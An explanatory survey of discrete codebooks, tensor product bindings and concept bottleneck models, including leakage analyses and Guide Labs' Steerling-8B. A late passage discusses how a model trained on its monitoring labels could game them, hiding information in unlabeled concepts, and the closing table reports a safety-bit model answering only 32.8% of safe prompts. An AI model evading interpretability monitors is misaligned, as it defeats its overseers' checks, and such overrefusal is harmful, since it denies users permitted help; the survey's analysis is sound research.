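In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) ran the most thorough early test of discrete codes in a transformer. They added codebooks to trained models and fine-tuned the whole network. Each codebook replaces a layer's output with the sum of the k codes most similar to it in direction. The training loss adds a codebook loss to the usual prediction loss, and gradients pass straight through the codebooks.

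Each attention head has its own codebook, which acts on the head's output before it enters the residual stream. Some models also have a codebook after each MLP. Queries, keys and attention weights work as before, so a head can still read from any position, but its output must be a sum of k codes. The residual stream has no codebook of its own. If only the heads have codebooks, the MLPs still write continuous vectors to it.

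The capacity of such a bottleneck, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose k codes from a codebook of C. Choosing 8 codes from 1,024 allows about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ combinations, or about 65 bits. A vector of 512 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 8,192 bits, about 126 times as much. With the codebooks of 10,000 codes that Tamkin and colleagues normally used, 8 codes carry about 91 bits.

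In their summary, Tamkin and colleagues describe a more than hundredfold reduction in information. That holds for a vector of 1,024 numbers with a single codebook. Their largest model, however, splits the vector between 16 heads, each with its own codebook. Each head outputs only 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits, so the reduction per head is about elevenfold.

### The 100-state machine

Tamkin and colleagues began with artificial data whose hidden structure they knew. A machine moves between 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and each state leads to ten others with equal probability. The transformer's only input is a string of digits, so it has to infer the machine's current state to predict the next digit. The table shows how often the models produced valid moves between states.

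| Location of codebooks | Codes chosen at a time (k) | Valid moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Heads and MLPs | 1 | 63.7% |
| Heads and MLPs | 4 | 76.3% |
| Heads and MLPs | 16 | 91.5% |
| Heads and MLPs | 128 | 95.8% |

Tamkin and colleagues analyzed the model with one code at every attention head and MLP. In its later MLP layers, many codes corresponded to a particular state. When one of these codes was active, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time on average. The best single neuron, set to detect the same share of cases, was right 70.5% of the time. Other codes identified a state together with the digit that followed it. There are 686 such combinations but only 128 neurons in a layer, too few for each combination to have its own neuron.

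Comparing codes with single neurons favors the codes, because a feature's direction doesn't have to line up with any neuron, so the interventions are more convincing. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active codes in the MLP layers with the codes for a different state, and the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to those appropriate for that state. Changing the code in just one MLP layer had much less effect. The model therefore represented the state in several layers, each with its own unrelated code.

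In later layers, different states increasingly shared a code, and states with the same code tended to have similar next digits. The codes apparently shifted from identifying the current state to predicting what comes next, which is the kind of compression the information bottleneck objective rewards.

The main weakness is that these clean codes come from a model that got more than a third of its moves wrong. The model also used few of the 10,000 codes in each codebook, only 11 in the first MLP layer and 1,027 in the second. Starting with fewer codes reduced accuracy, so codes that end up unused may still help during training.

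### Codes in language models

Tamkin and colleagues then added codebooks to a 24-layer language model with 410 million parameters and trained it on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 50.5% |
| Heads, 8 codes each | 46.7% |
| Heads, 64 codes each | 48.4% |
| MLPs, 100 codes each | 42.5% |
| MLPs, split into 16 groups of 64 codes | 48.5% |
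| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 46.8% |

With eight codes per head, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary model less than half its size. The codebooks also cut its speed by half or more.

Some codes had clear meanings, such as months, years in the 2000s, or names beginning with B. For a selection of these, a code's precision was over 30% higher on average than that of the best neuron in the network. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing codes with simple meanings gave the codes an advantage. Even a clear code could be active in odd places: in a smaller model trained on children's stories, one code for fighting was active on "the" but not on the word "quarrel" next to it. In the Stanford AI Lab's project summary, *codebook features*, Tamkin and colleagues write that many codes in the larger model "appear uninterpretable at a glance".

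Activating a code could change what the model wrote about. In the story model, activating the dragon codes raised the share of stories that mentioned dragons from 2.5% to 65%. In the Wikipedia model, replacing one code in each relevant codebook with a football code raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 47.5%, and replacing all eight codes in each raised it to 95%. The test was lenient because it only looked for certain words, so a text containing "game" counted as being about video games.

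Accuracy fell to 31.2% when Tamkin and colleagues trained only the codebooks and froze the rest of the model. The network has to change during training to work with codes, so the codes describe the retrained network rather than the original.

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) trained a codebook of eight codes on the activations of V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video by predicting missing parts. Liu kept the model frozen so that any structure in the codes would have to come from it. The mix of codes differed between pairs of action categories, such as actions with different grasps, but the codes carried only 0.04 to 0.12 bits about the category, compared with the 1 bit needed to tell two equally common categories apart. Liu concludes that the model represents different actions as gradual variations on a common core. Eight codes are too few to rule out finer categories, but neither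 study found ready-made symbols in a continuous network.

### Discrete messages and attractors

Another approach keeps each module's internal state continuous and discretizes only the messages between modules. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (2021) cuts each message into segments and quantizes every segment with the same codebook. With four segments and 512 codes, about 69 billion messages are possible. The paper compares the codes to the word "cat", which lets people communicate even though each has a somewhat different idea of cats. Discrete messages improved generalization to new situations in transformers, modular networks and graph networks. Like most of the workspace experiments, these experiments provide evidence about performance but not about what the messages mean.

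*Discrete, Compositional, and Symbolic Representations through Attractor Dynamics* (2023) proposes a more brain-like way to discretize. An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points. Suppose a unit repeatedly updates its value x by adding half of x − x³. Starting from 0.2, it moves through 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80 and 0.94 towards 1. It also approaches 1 from 0.9, but from −0.1 it approaches −1. The unit thus turns a range of values into two symbols without a lookup table. Every step is smooth, but in this example the gradient shrinks to zero as the unit settles, so training still becomes difficult once the choice is nearly complete.

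### When a winner-take-all layer finds the right factors

None of these methods guarantees that a code will stand for a single concept. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) proves that its bottleneck guarantees this under certain conditions. The bottleneck divides its units into groups. In each group, the unit with the highest value outputs 1 and the others output 0. A linear readout uses the active units to solve many tasks at once.

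In a hypothetical example, objects are red or blue, and circles or squares. One code has a group of units for color and another for shape. A scrambled code keeps the color group but replaces the shape group with two units, P and Q. P is active for red circles and blue squares, and Q for red squares and blue circles. Both codes carry the same two bits, so the information bottleneck objective cannot distinguish them.

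The linear readout can rule out the scrambled code. It gives each unit a number and adds up the numbers of the active ones. Suppose one task requires a total of 1 for circles and 0 for squares. With the scrambled code, red + P and blue + Q must each equal 1, so the four numbers add up to 2. But red + Q and blue + P must each equal 0, so the same four numbers add up to 0. No set of numbers satisfies both conditions, so the network can solve the task only with a different code.

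The general proof is similar. Let z list the true categories, with a 1 for each category that is present, and let ẑ be the output of the bottleneck. The tasks require the totals Wz, and the readout produces W_out ẑ. If the network solves every task perfectly, Wz = W_out ẑ. If the tasks are also varied enough for W to have full rank, z must be a linear function of ẑ. When all combinations of categories occur and the groups match the true factors in number and size, each group must then represent one factor and each unit one category, though the order of the groups and of the units within them is arbitrary.

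Training does not always find the perfect solution. With five factors of five categories each, three of five runs solved all the tasks, and all three had the predicted code. When Gutheil and colleagues gave every group ten units, more than it needed, four of five runs still found a clean code. In the fifth, the spare units in one group carried information about a second factor, so a wider bottleneck leaves more room for codes that mix factors. Ordinary softmax groups often had no clearly dominant unit, so Gutheil and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax with hard choices, which makes each group select exactly one unit.

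The resulting codes made new tasks easy to learn. Gutheil and colleagues measured the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. On unseen combinations, a classifier trained on the codes scored 0.993 after 100 examples, while one trained on the scrambled inputs scored 0.973 after 4,400. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the network that produced the codes had already trained on 50 related tasks. On simple images of colored shapes, the method recovered every category in three of five runs.

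### A bottleneck that collapsed to two symbols

Fang (2026), in *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models*, is much more pessimistic about training symbols by gradient descent. Fang trained a Gumbel-softmax bottleneck with 64 symbols on image features, using object names from a scripted teacher that was right 70% of the time. In four of five runs, the bottleneck collapsed to about two symbols. Measures against collapse, such as a higher temperature or a reward for variety, kept between 4 and 17 symbols in use, but the network named at most 9.2% of objects correctly, compared with 2.8% by chance.

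The results do not support Fang's broad claim that this is a structural limit and that gradients from language can never safely enter a discrete layer. Gutheil and colleagues passed gradients from their tasks through a Gumbel-softmax layer, and most of their runs found exactly the right symbols. They had dozens of varied tasks with accurate targets, whereas Fang had one task with noisy labels and tried only six configurations. The quality and variety of the training signal may explain the difference.

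Fang instead assigns symbols without gradient training. A fixed random projection maps each input to one of the 64 symbols, and a table counts how often each symbol occurs with each name. If a symbol has occurred 40 times with "red cube" and 3 times with "blue ball", the system labels it "red cube". When several objects share a symbol, a clustering step splits it. With 36 objects, the system named 97.2% correctly, compared with 22.2% without splitting. However, the projection does not tend to group objects by meaning, so the table attaches names to arbitrary regions rather than to concepts the network has formed.

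### Predicting and reasoning in codes

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses codebooks to improve language models rather than to explain them. Its model, ConceptLM, predicts a "concept" for the next four tokens before predicting the tokens themselves. It averages the vectors of each group of four tokens, splits the average into segments, and learns a codebook of 64 codes for each segment. The predicted concept is a weighted blend of these codes, which the model adds to the vectors of the upcoming tokens.

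The table gives the perplexity (lower is better) of models based on GPT-2 on web text. ContextLM is an earlier model that also works with groups of tokens, but it uses continuous vectors and has no explicit concept to predict.

| Parameters | Standard | Standard plus two layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 22.04 | 21.22 | 20.68 | 20.56 |
| 355 million | 17.97 | 17.67 | 17.03 | 16.81 |
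| 774 million | 16.01 | 15.89 | 15.41 | 15.20 |
| 1.5 billion | 14.99 | 14.94 | 14.60 | 14.40 |

ConceptLM beats a standard model with the same number of layers, but ContextLM achieves most of the improvement without codes. In a separate comparison of 410-million-parameter models, ContextLM was slightly ahead, at 8.67 to ConceptLM's 8.70. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from working with groups of tokens. ConceptLM is also not a strict bottleneck, because the blend can carry continuous information and the ordinary token vectors continue alongside it. Liu and colleagues also added the method to an existing 8-billion-parameter model, which raised its average score on four benchmarks by 0.4 points.

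*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu et al., 2026) uses discrete codes for reasoning. Language models usually solve problems by writing out their steps, which takes many tokens. Some newer methods save tokens by passing continuous vectors from step to step, but they lose much of the accuracy. On grade-school math problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 83.1% when it wrote out its reasoning. Two continuous methods, Coconut and CoLaR, scored 16.9% and 40.0%.

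Chang and colleagues turn written solutions into images, compress the images with a vision model, and quantize the result into discrete codes. They add the codes to the language model's vocabulary as new tokens, so the model can learn to produce them in the same way as words. This makes the reasoning up to 20 times shorter, and the method outperforms earlier latent reasoning methods on five benchmarks. At each step, the model feeds back a single discrete token, but it can still attend to the continuous vectors at earlier positions, so the tokens don't have to carry all of the reasoning.

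A separate decoder translates the codes back into text. Liu warns that a language model used as the decoder can produce fluent descriptions from its own knowledge, even when the representation contains little information. Chang and colleagues partly guard against this by rewarding codes whose translation leads another model to the right answer. Such a translation is useful, but it may not describe how the first model reached its answer.

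### Binding symbols to roles

A list of codes can say that John, a girl and loving are involved without saying who loves whom. Smolensky's tensor product representation solves this by giving each role a vector too. It binds each filler f to its role r with an outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and then adds up the results:

T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …

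Let John be the vector (1, 2), the girl (3, −1), the role of lover (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved (0.8, −0.6). The two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

| Step in "John loves the girl" | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John bound to lover | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| The girl bound to beloved | 2.4, −1.8 | −0.8, 0.6 |
| Sum, T | 3.0, −1.0 | 0.4, 2.2 |

Multiplying T by the lover vector identifies the lover. The top row gives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for John. Multiplying T by the beloved vector gives (3, −1), the vector for the girl. The same four vectors produce a different matrix for "The girl loves John", so John has one code in both sentences, which the unit John-agent did not provide.

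Unbinding is attention without softmax. Multiplying T by a role vector r gives the sum of the fillers, each weighted by the dot product of its role with r. Here r is the query, the stored roles are the keys and the fillers are the values.

If the role vectors overlap, the retrieved fillers mix. With lover at (1, 0) and beloved at (0.6, 0.8), the same multiplication returns John plus 0.6 times the girl. This can be corrected exactly if no role vector is a linear combination of the others. Size is a bigger problem. Binding a filler of 10 numbers to a role of 10 numbers produces 100 numbers, and binding that result to another role of 10 numbers produces 1,000.

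### A network that chose its own symbols and roles

Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017), in *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, tested whether a network would learn useful symbols and roles by itself. They replaced one recurrent layer in a network that answers questions about Wikipedia passages. For each word, the new layer assigns a weight to each of 100 symbols and 20 roles. It uses these weights to compute one weighted sum of the symbol vectors and another of the role vectors, then binds the two sums with an outer product.

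The paper calls this selection attention, but it has no queries or keys. The weights come directly from the current word and the layer's previous output. A penalty during training pushes them towards a single symbol and a single role:

Q(a) = Σ aᵢ²(1 − aᵢ)² + (Σ aᵢ² − 1)²

The penalty on the list of weights a is 0 if one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, and 0.375 if two weights are 0.5 each. Nothing enforces a single choice after training, so the codes are only approximately discrete.

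The new layer had little effect on accuracy. The network gave exactly the right answer to 66.6% of test questions, compared with 67.1% for the original, and scored one point higher on the validation set. However, these scores come from a version with 600 symbols and 100 roles, which is larger than the one Palangi and colleagues interpreted.

Several roles matched grammar that nobody had taught the network. Role 6 separated subjects from objects. It was strongly active for 111 of 124 uses of "he" and all 77 uses of "they", but for only 1 of 27 uses of "him" and none of the 34 uses of "them". Of the words strongly assigned to role 9, 96% were determiners such as "the" and "an".

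The symbols were less consistent. One mostly covered occupations, such as "composer" and "chemist", but also "how" and "strict". Another covered every use of "March" and "June" but none of "May" or "September". A third combined "phrase", "wrong" and "God" with no apparent theme.

The symbols could still help explain mistakes. When asked what genre of TV show *Doctor Who* is, the network answered "Time Lord". It had given "Who" the symbol it normally used for the question word, which may explain why its answer would have suited a question about who someone is. Palangi and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the symbol to see whether the answer would change.

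The network also made limited use of tensor products, since each word had a single binding and no vector held a whole structure. *A Simple Recurrent Unit with Reduced Tensor Product Representations* (2018) describes a later network that combines several bindings and explicitly binds and unbinds at each step. *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling* (2017) uses unbinding to write image captions, extracting one word at a time from a representation of the whole sentence. Its network outperformed standard recurrent networks, and its roles contained enough information to predict each word's part of speech.

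## Forcing predictions through named concepts

Palangi and colleagues had to work out what their network's symbols stood for after training, and some symbols had no apparent theme. With a concept bottleneck, people choose the concepts and label examples of them before training, and the network then has to make its predictions through units that stand for those concepts.

### From picture to concepts to prediction

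Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its standard form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A network g turns an input x into a list of concept scores, and a second network f turns those scores into a prediction. Since f never receives x, the prediction depends on the input only through the scores. One can convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to one unit per concept.

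Each training example needs labels c for the concepts as well as the right answer y. Joint training minimizes a loss with two parts:

L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

The first part penalizes wrong answers, the second penalizes wrong concept scores, and λ sets their relative weight. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network. Sequential training instead trains g to predict the concepts, then trains f on g's scores. Independent training uses the true concept labels as f's inputs during training, so f receives g's scores only at test time.

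In this invented bird classifier, f multiplies three concept scores by fixed weights and adds up the results for each species.

| Concept | Score for one photo | Crow weight | Hawk weight | Goldfinch weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.9 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Hooked beak | 0.1 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Yellow breast | 0.2 | −3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 2.1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Softmax turns these totals into a 62% chance of a crow and 34% of a goldfinch. The bird is really a goldfinch in deep shade, and a person looking at the photo can see its yellow breast. If the person sets the yellow-breast score to 1, the totals become −0.3, −0.5 and 4.7, and the chance of a goldfinch rises to 99% without any retraining.

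If the same photo were used in training, the species part of the loss would be 1.08 and the concept errors would add up to 1.82, mostly because of the yellow breast. With λ = 1, the concept errors would make up most of the loss. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for birds, which would reduce the concept errors' contribution to about 0.02 and leave considerable room to adjust the scores to improve the species prediction.

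They tested the design on two datasets. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing color. The other contains knee x-rays. For each x-ray, the model rates ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and then grades the severity of arthritis.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts | Error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|---|
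| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |

The 9.3% comes from linear classifiers that tried to read the concepts from the ordinary network's activations. The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on x-rays but lowered accuracy on birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. When Koh and colleagues simulated a person correcting some of the concept mistakes, the bottleneck network's accuracy rose well above the ordinary network's. A network that predicted the concepts only as a side task made the fewest species errors, 16.2%, but correcting its concepts would not change its species predictions, which do not depend on them.

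### When "black wings" also means "crow"

Correcting a concept's score helps only if the score measures only that concept. Suppose crows, blackbirds and goldfinches all have black wings, and after training the "black wings" score is about 0.95 for crows, 0.85 for blackbirds and 0.75 for goldfinches. Every score is above 0.5, so the concept accuracy is perfect. But the model can use the scores to tell the species apart, which it could not do with the true label, because that is "yes" for all three.

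*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage, which occurs when a concept's score carries more information about the answer than the concept itself does. If the three species are equally common, the label carries 0 bits about the species and the score carries 1.58 bits. The paper distinguishes task leakage from inter-concept leakage, where one concept's score carries information about another concept, and from bypasses, where information from the input reaches the final prediction without passing through the concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the team helps it predict "male".

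Now suppose a person checks a photo of a goldfinch, confirms that the wings are black, and raises the score for black wings from 0.75 to 1. The classifier has learned that the highest scores belong to crows, so the correct edit makes it misclassify the goldfinch. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy with the true concepts, and warns that corrections can lower a leaky model's accuracy in this way.

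Joint training directly rewards leakage. In an example from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a network learns two yes-or-no concepts and predicts whether at least one is true. When the first is false, the answer depends on the second, so the network can reduce its loss by raising the first concept's score whenever the second concept is true. This leakage appears as extra structure in the distribution of the first concept's scores.

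### Reading odd and even from fours and fives

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. The researchers removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then chose "is a four" and "is a five" as the concepts. Both labels were "no" for every remaining picture, so they could not help to separate odd digits from even ones. The researchers trained the concept scores first, froze them, and trained a second network to predict odd or even from the scores, which it did correctly 69% of the time.

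They argue that the leak occurs because a score reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Some digits look more like a four than others do, so the scores arrange the pictures by appearance even though every answer is "no". Appearance helps predict whether a digit is odd or even, and the single direction in which the pictures vary most is enough to do so with 86% accuracy. Random concepts with no meaning also leaked information, and using more of them increased the leakage.

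In another of their experiments, the input depended on three independent numbers, and the task was to determine whether at least two were positive. The bottleneck left out one concept, with units for the signs of only two of the numbers. When those two signs differ, the answer depends entirely on the third number. A classifier given the true labels for the two signs scored 0.875 on the ranking measure that Gutheil and colleagues used, where 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third number, which is not part of either label.

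Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unlabeled unit for the missing concept, but it did not consistently learn that concept and sometimes encoded information about the other two. They also tried forcing units to be uncorrelated, but could still predict each concept from units assigned to other concepts, which is possible because uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other.

### How much do bird concepts explain?

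CUB remained the standard test for these models, but its labels make leakage hard to notice. If more than half the photographs of crows show black wings, researchers mark every crow as having black wings. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) explains that the original labels are too noisy to work well without this step. But a model can then get every concept right by recognizing the species and recalling its list of attributes, without looking at the wings.

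Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species-wide labels matched the photographs' original labels only 82% of the time. The best classifier given only the original labels, without the picture, identified the species 37.5% of the time, whereas the reported accuracy of concept bottleneck models is commonly above 70%. A model could exceed 37.5% using only the concepts, because each photograph was labeled by one paid annotator, who made mistakes, and because a picture can show degrees of a feature that a yes-or-no label omits. But the gap is too large to credit to the concepts without further evidence.

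Part of the gap arises because information can bypass the concept scores. In a concept embedding model, a popular variant, each concept has a vector as well as a score. With the original labels, one such model identified 67.5% of species, but a classifier given only its concept scores identified 52.2%, and the difference came from information in the vectors.

The concept scores also contain information about the species. Saralajew and colleagues trained networks to predict concepts, froze them, and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores. The classifier was right 72% of the time when each score could depend on the whole picture, but only 43% of the time when each score could depend only on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels. The lower figure is much closer to the accuracy possible from the true concept labels.

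Even the patch-based scores did not always come from the right part of the bird. After training on species-wide labels, the strongest patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network largely predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the most distinctive part of many species. Training on the original labels raised the figure for body concepts to 46%, but the figures for tail and leg concepts were only 8% and 4%.

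### What the remedies cost

The figures below come from Koh et al., Mahinpei et al., and Saralajew et al. "Species in the scores" is how often a classifier identified the species from the concept scores alone.

| Remedy | Effect on leakage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the concepts before the task | Removes the direct incentive, but the digit scores still leaked | Wrong species rise from 19.9% to 24.3% |
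| Add unlabeled units | Labeled units still mix concepts | Some of the prediction has no name |
| Round scores to yes or no | Species in the scores falls from 57% to 52% with original labels, but barely changes with species-wide ones | The scores lose their graded evidence |
| Compute each score from a small patch | Species in the scores falls from 72% to 43% | Concept accuracy falls from 95.8% to 90.4% |
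| Use the original label for each photo | Scores more often come from the right body part | A bottleneck model's species accuracy falls from 72.6% to 58.2% |

Rounding has little effect with species-wide labels because 112 yes-or-no answers are more than enough to identify 200 species. Eight answers would be enough if each species had a different combination.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) presented a design that accounts for how concepts depend on one another and showed no leakage in tests on small images. One test shuffles the concepts, after which a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance. A competing design that learns concepts without human labels leaked strongly.

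Removing all leakage may not be desirable. According to Saralajew and colleagues, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need extra information to be accurate and to respond well to corrections. They accept this, but want developers to locate the extra information before crediting a model's accuracy to its concepts. Incomplete lists are a much larger problem in language, where no list of 112 attributes could come close to covering what a text is about.

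### Concepts between the last layer and the next word

Guide Labs has taken the design furthest in language models. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) introduced a concept module, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes the finished model, Steerling-8B. All the results below come from the company itself.

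The module sits between the last transformer layer and the output head, the matrix that turns a final vector into scores for each possible token. Attention therefore has no concept bottleneck in any layer. Steerling-8B's attention pattern is unusual because the model fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 rather than writing strictly from left to right, but the queries, keys and values are ordinary continuous vectors.

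The module splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a sum of vectors for labeled concepts, each multiplied by a score between 0 and 1. The second, û, is a similar sum for about 100,000 unlabeled concepts that the model forms during training. The remainder, ε, is whatever the other two leave out. Because the output head is linear, multiplying each part by it separately gives that part's exact contribution to any token's score.

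The 2025 version passed on only k̂ + û, so every prediction had to go through the concepts. Guide Labs later retested this design and found that dropping the remainder hurt the model's abilities too much. In Steerling-8B, k̂, û and the remainder add up to the original h, so unless someone edits a concept, the output head receives the same vector it would without the module. Any pressure to use concepts therefore comes from training, when Guide Labs randomly removes the remainder at a rate of 10%, and later 30%.

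### Labels for a trillion tokens

Nobody could label that much text by hand, so Guide Labs built an automatic system called Atlas.

1. Atlas splits 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model writes 10 to 15 tags for each. This yields about 14 million different tags.
2. It groups similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discards those with no common theme, names the rest with a language model, and merges near-duplicates. About 33,700 labels remain, nearly all of them for subject matter, with a few for tone, demographic references and AI alignment.
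3. A smaller network learns to assign these labels and applies them to about 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

The labels apply to whole passages, but Steerling-8B scores concepts at every token. During training, it combines the token scores k_t into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

p = 1 − Π (1 − k_t)

If three tokens score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, p is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. The loss compares p with the passage's label, so one high-scoring token is enough to match a positive label. Other terms in the loss train the unlabeled concepts to reconstruct what the labeled ones miss and discourage the two groups from overlapping.

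Guide Labs tested whether the names made sense to people. Annotators saw only the words that occur unusually often in passages with a given label, and in 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognizable concept. In a follow-up with 34 concepts, other annotators rated how well different names fitted the words, from 1 to 5. Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but incorrect concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the labels describe the text sensibly, though it doesn't test what information the scores in Steerling-8B carry.

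The labels are also noisy. When the smaller network labeled new passages, a language model rated the labels' relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present.

### The share that bypasses the labels

Guide Labs reports a "concept contribution" of 87.6%. This is the concepts' share of a token's score when each part's contribution is measured by its absolute size. The remaining 12.4% comes from ε, which bypasses both kinds of concept.

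However, the 87.6% counts labeled and unlabeled concepts together. If, for some token, the labeled concepts contribute 1, the unlabeled ones 6 and the remainder 1, the concept contribution is 7/8, or 87.5%. It would be the same if the labeled concepts contributed 6 and the unlabeled ones 1. The share that bypasses the labeled concepts is therefore at least 12.4% on average and could be far higher. The unlabeled part may well be large, since Guide Labs trains it to capture whatever the labeled concepts don't explain.

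### Accuracy and steering

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, above LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) but below LLaMA3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). Guide Labs emphasizes that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also differ in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the module's effect on performance. All of these models are far behind those of late 2026.

The company made a better comparison by training small models with and without the module. It concludes that the module worsens performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. The labeled and unlabeled parts also became more independent in larger models, and the share of predictions passing through concepts rose. These trends come from four levels of compute, the largest about 1/250 of what Steerling-8B used. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B,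 fairly close to the actual 2.72.

To steer the model towards a concept, Guide Labs added the concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers before the module. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how strongly it expressed the concept.

| Method | Concept | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
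| Steering after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main training, steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it damaged the text. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers added their vectors. Guide Labs then trained the model further, in part by adding concept vectors and rewarding it for using words typical of the concept. This improved the scores for both concept expression and text quality, but the combined score only matched what a simple prompt had achieved before the extra training.

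### Could the labels come loose?

The LessWrong forum post *Steerling-8B* objects that Guide Labs trains its model to match the labels later used to inspect it. The model might then appear interpretable even though the labeled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Some AI safety researchers call training on a monitoring tool's output "the most forbidden technique", because a model may learn to produce the desired readings without behaving as those readings suggest.

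Taken literally, the objection is wrong about Steerling-8B. The labeled concepts are part of the sum that determines each token, so removing one changes the token scores by exactly the calculated amount. But this doesn't show that the labels are right, because it would be true of any way of splitting h. One could pick an arbitrary vector v, name it "honesty", and write h as v plus the rest. The contribution of v would still be exact, even though the name would be meaningless.

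The words that each concept's vector promotes are better evidence. A language model compared the top words with the concept's name and rated the match at 3.73 out of 5 after the main training, which had not directly rewarded such a match. The later score of 3.77 is less informative because the steering exercises had rewarded the match by then. The steering results also show that many vectors push the text towards the named subject.

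These results don't rule out leakage. Guide Labs acknowledges that a "sports" score could also carry information about gender, in which case its calculated contribution would be correct but its name would be incomplete. During the main training, the company limited leakage by often replacing the model's own scores with the correct labels. It phased out the replacement in the further training, which gave the model more opportunity to encode other information in the scores. The penalty for overlap only discourages linear correlation between labeled and unlabeled concepts, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that concepts can leak without any correlation. None of the company's four interpretability measures tests whether a labeled score carries extra information.

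A deeper limitation is that the module receives a vector only after the transformer layers have computed it using ordinary, unlabeled activations. If the module outputs "risk and danger" for an answer about investing, this may describe what the model is about to write without explaining why it writes it. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable.

The worry about gaming the labels seems weaker for the training done so far, because the labels describe the training text and a model gains nothing by mislabeling it. The worry would be stronger if developers rewarded a model for the concepts it uses to reach a decision, which Guide Labs proposes as future work. A model penalized for using a labeled concept could carry the same information in the unlabeled part.

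### A transformer with one labeled bit

*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) puts a much smaller named bottleneck halfway through a language model with 1 billion parameters. An added attention layer reads the whole prompt and sets a single bit to 1 for "safe" or 0 for "unsafe". The upper layers then attend to a code that contains this bit and some unlabeled bits. The model draws the unlabeled bits at random when it generates text, so the upper layers have to get the prompt's meaning from the ordinary hidden states.

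Feng and colleagues first trained the bit to classify prompts. They then trained the model on prompts that were each paired with two responses, a helpful one when the bit was 1 and a refusal when it was 0. Only the bit distinguished the two cases, so the model had to rely on it to predict the response.

| Setting of the bit | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no bit | 94.8% | 42.0% |
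| Set to 1 by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Set to 0 by hand | 0% | 100% |
| Set by the model | 32.8% | 99.5% |

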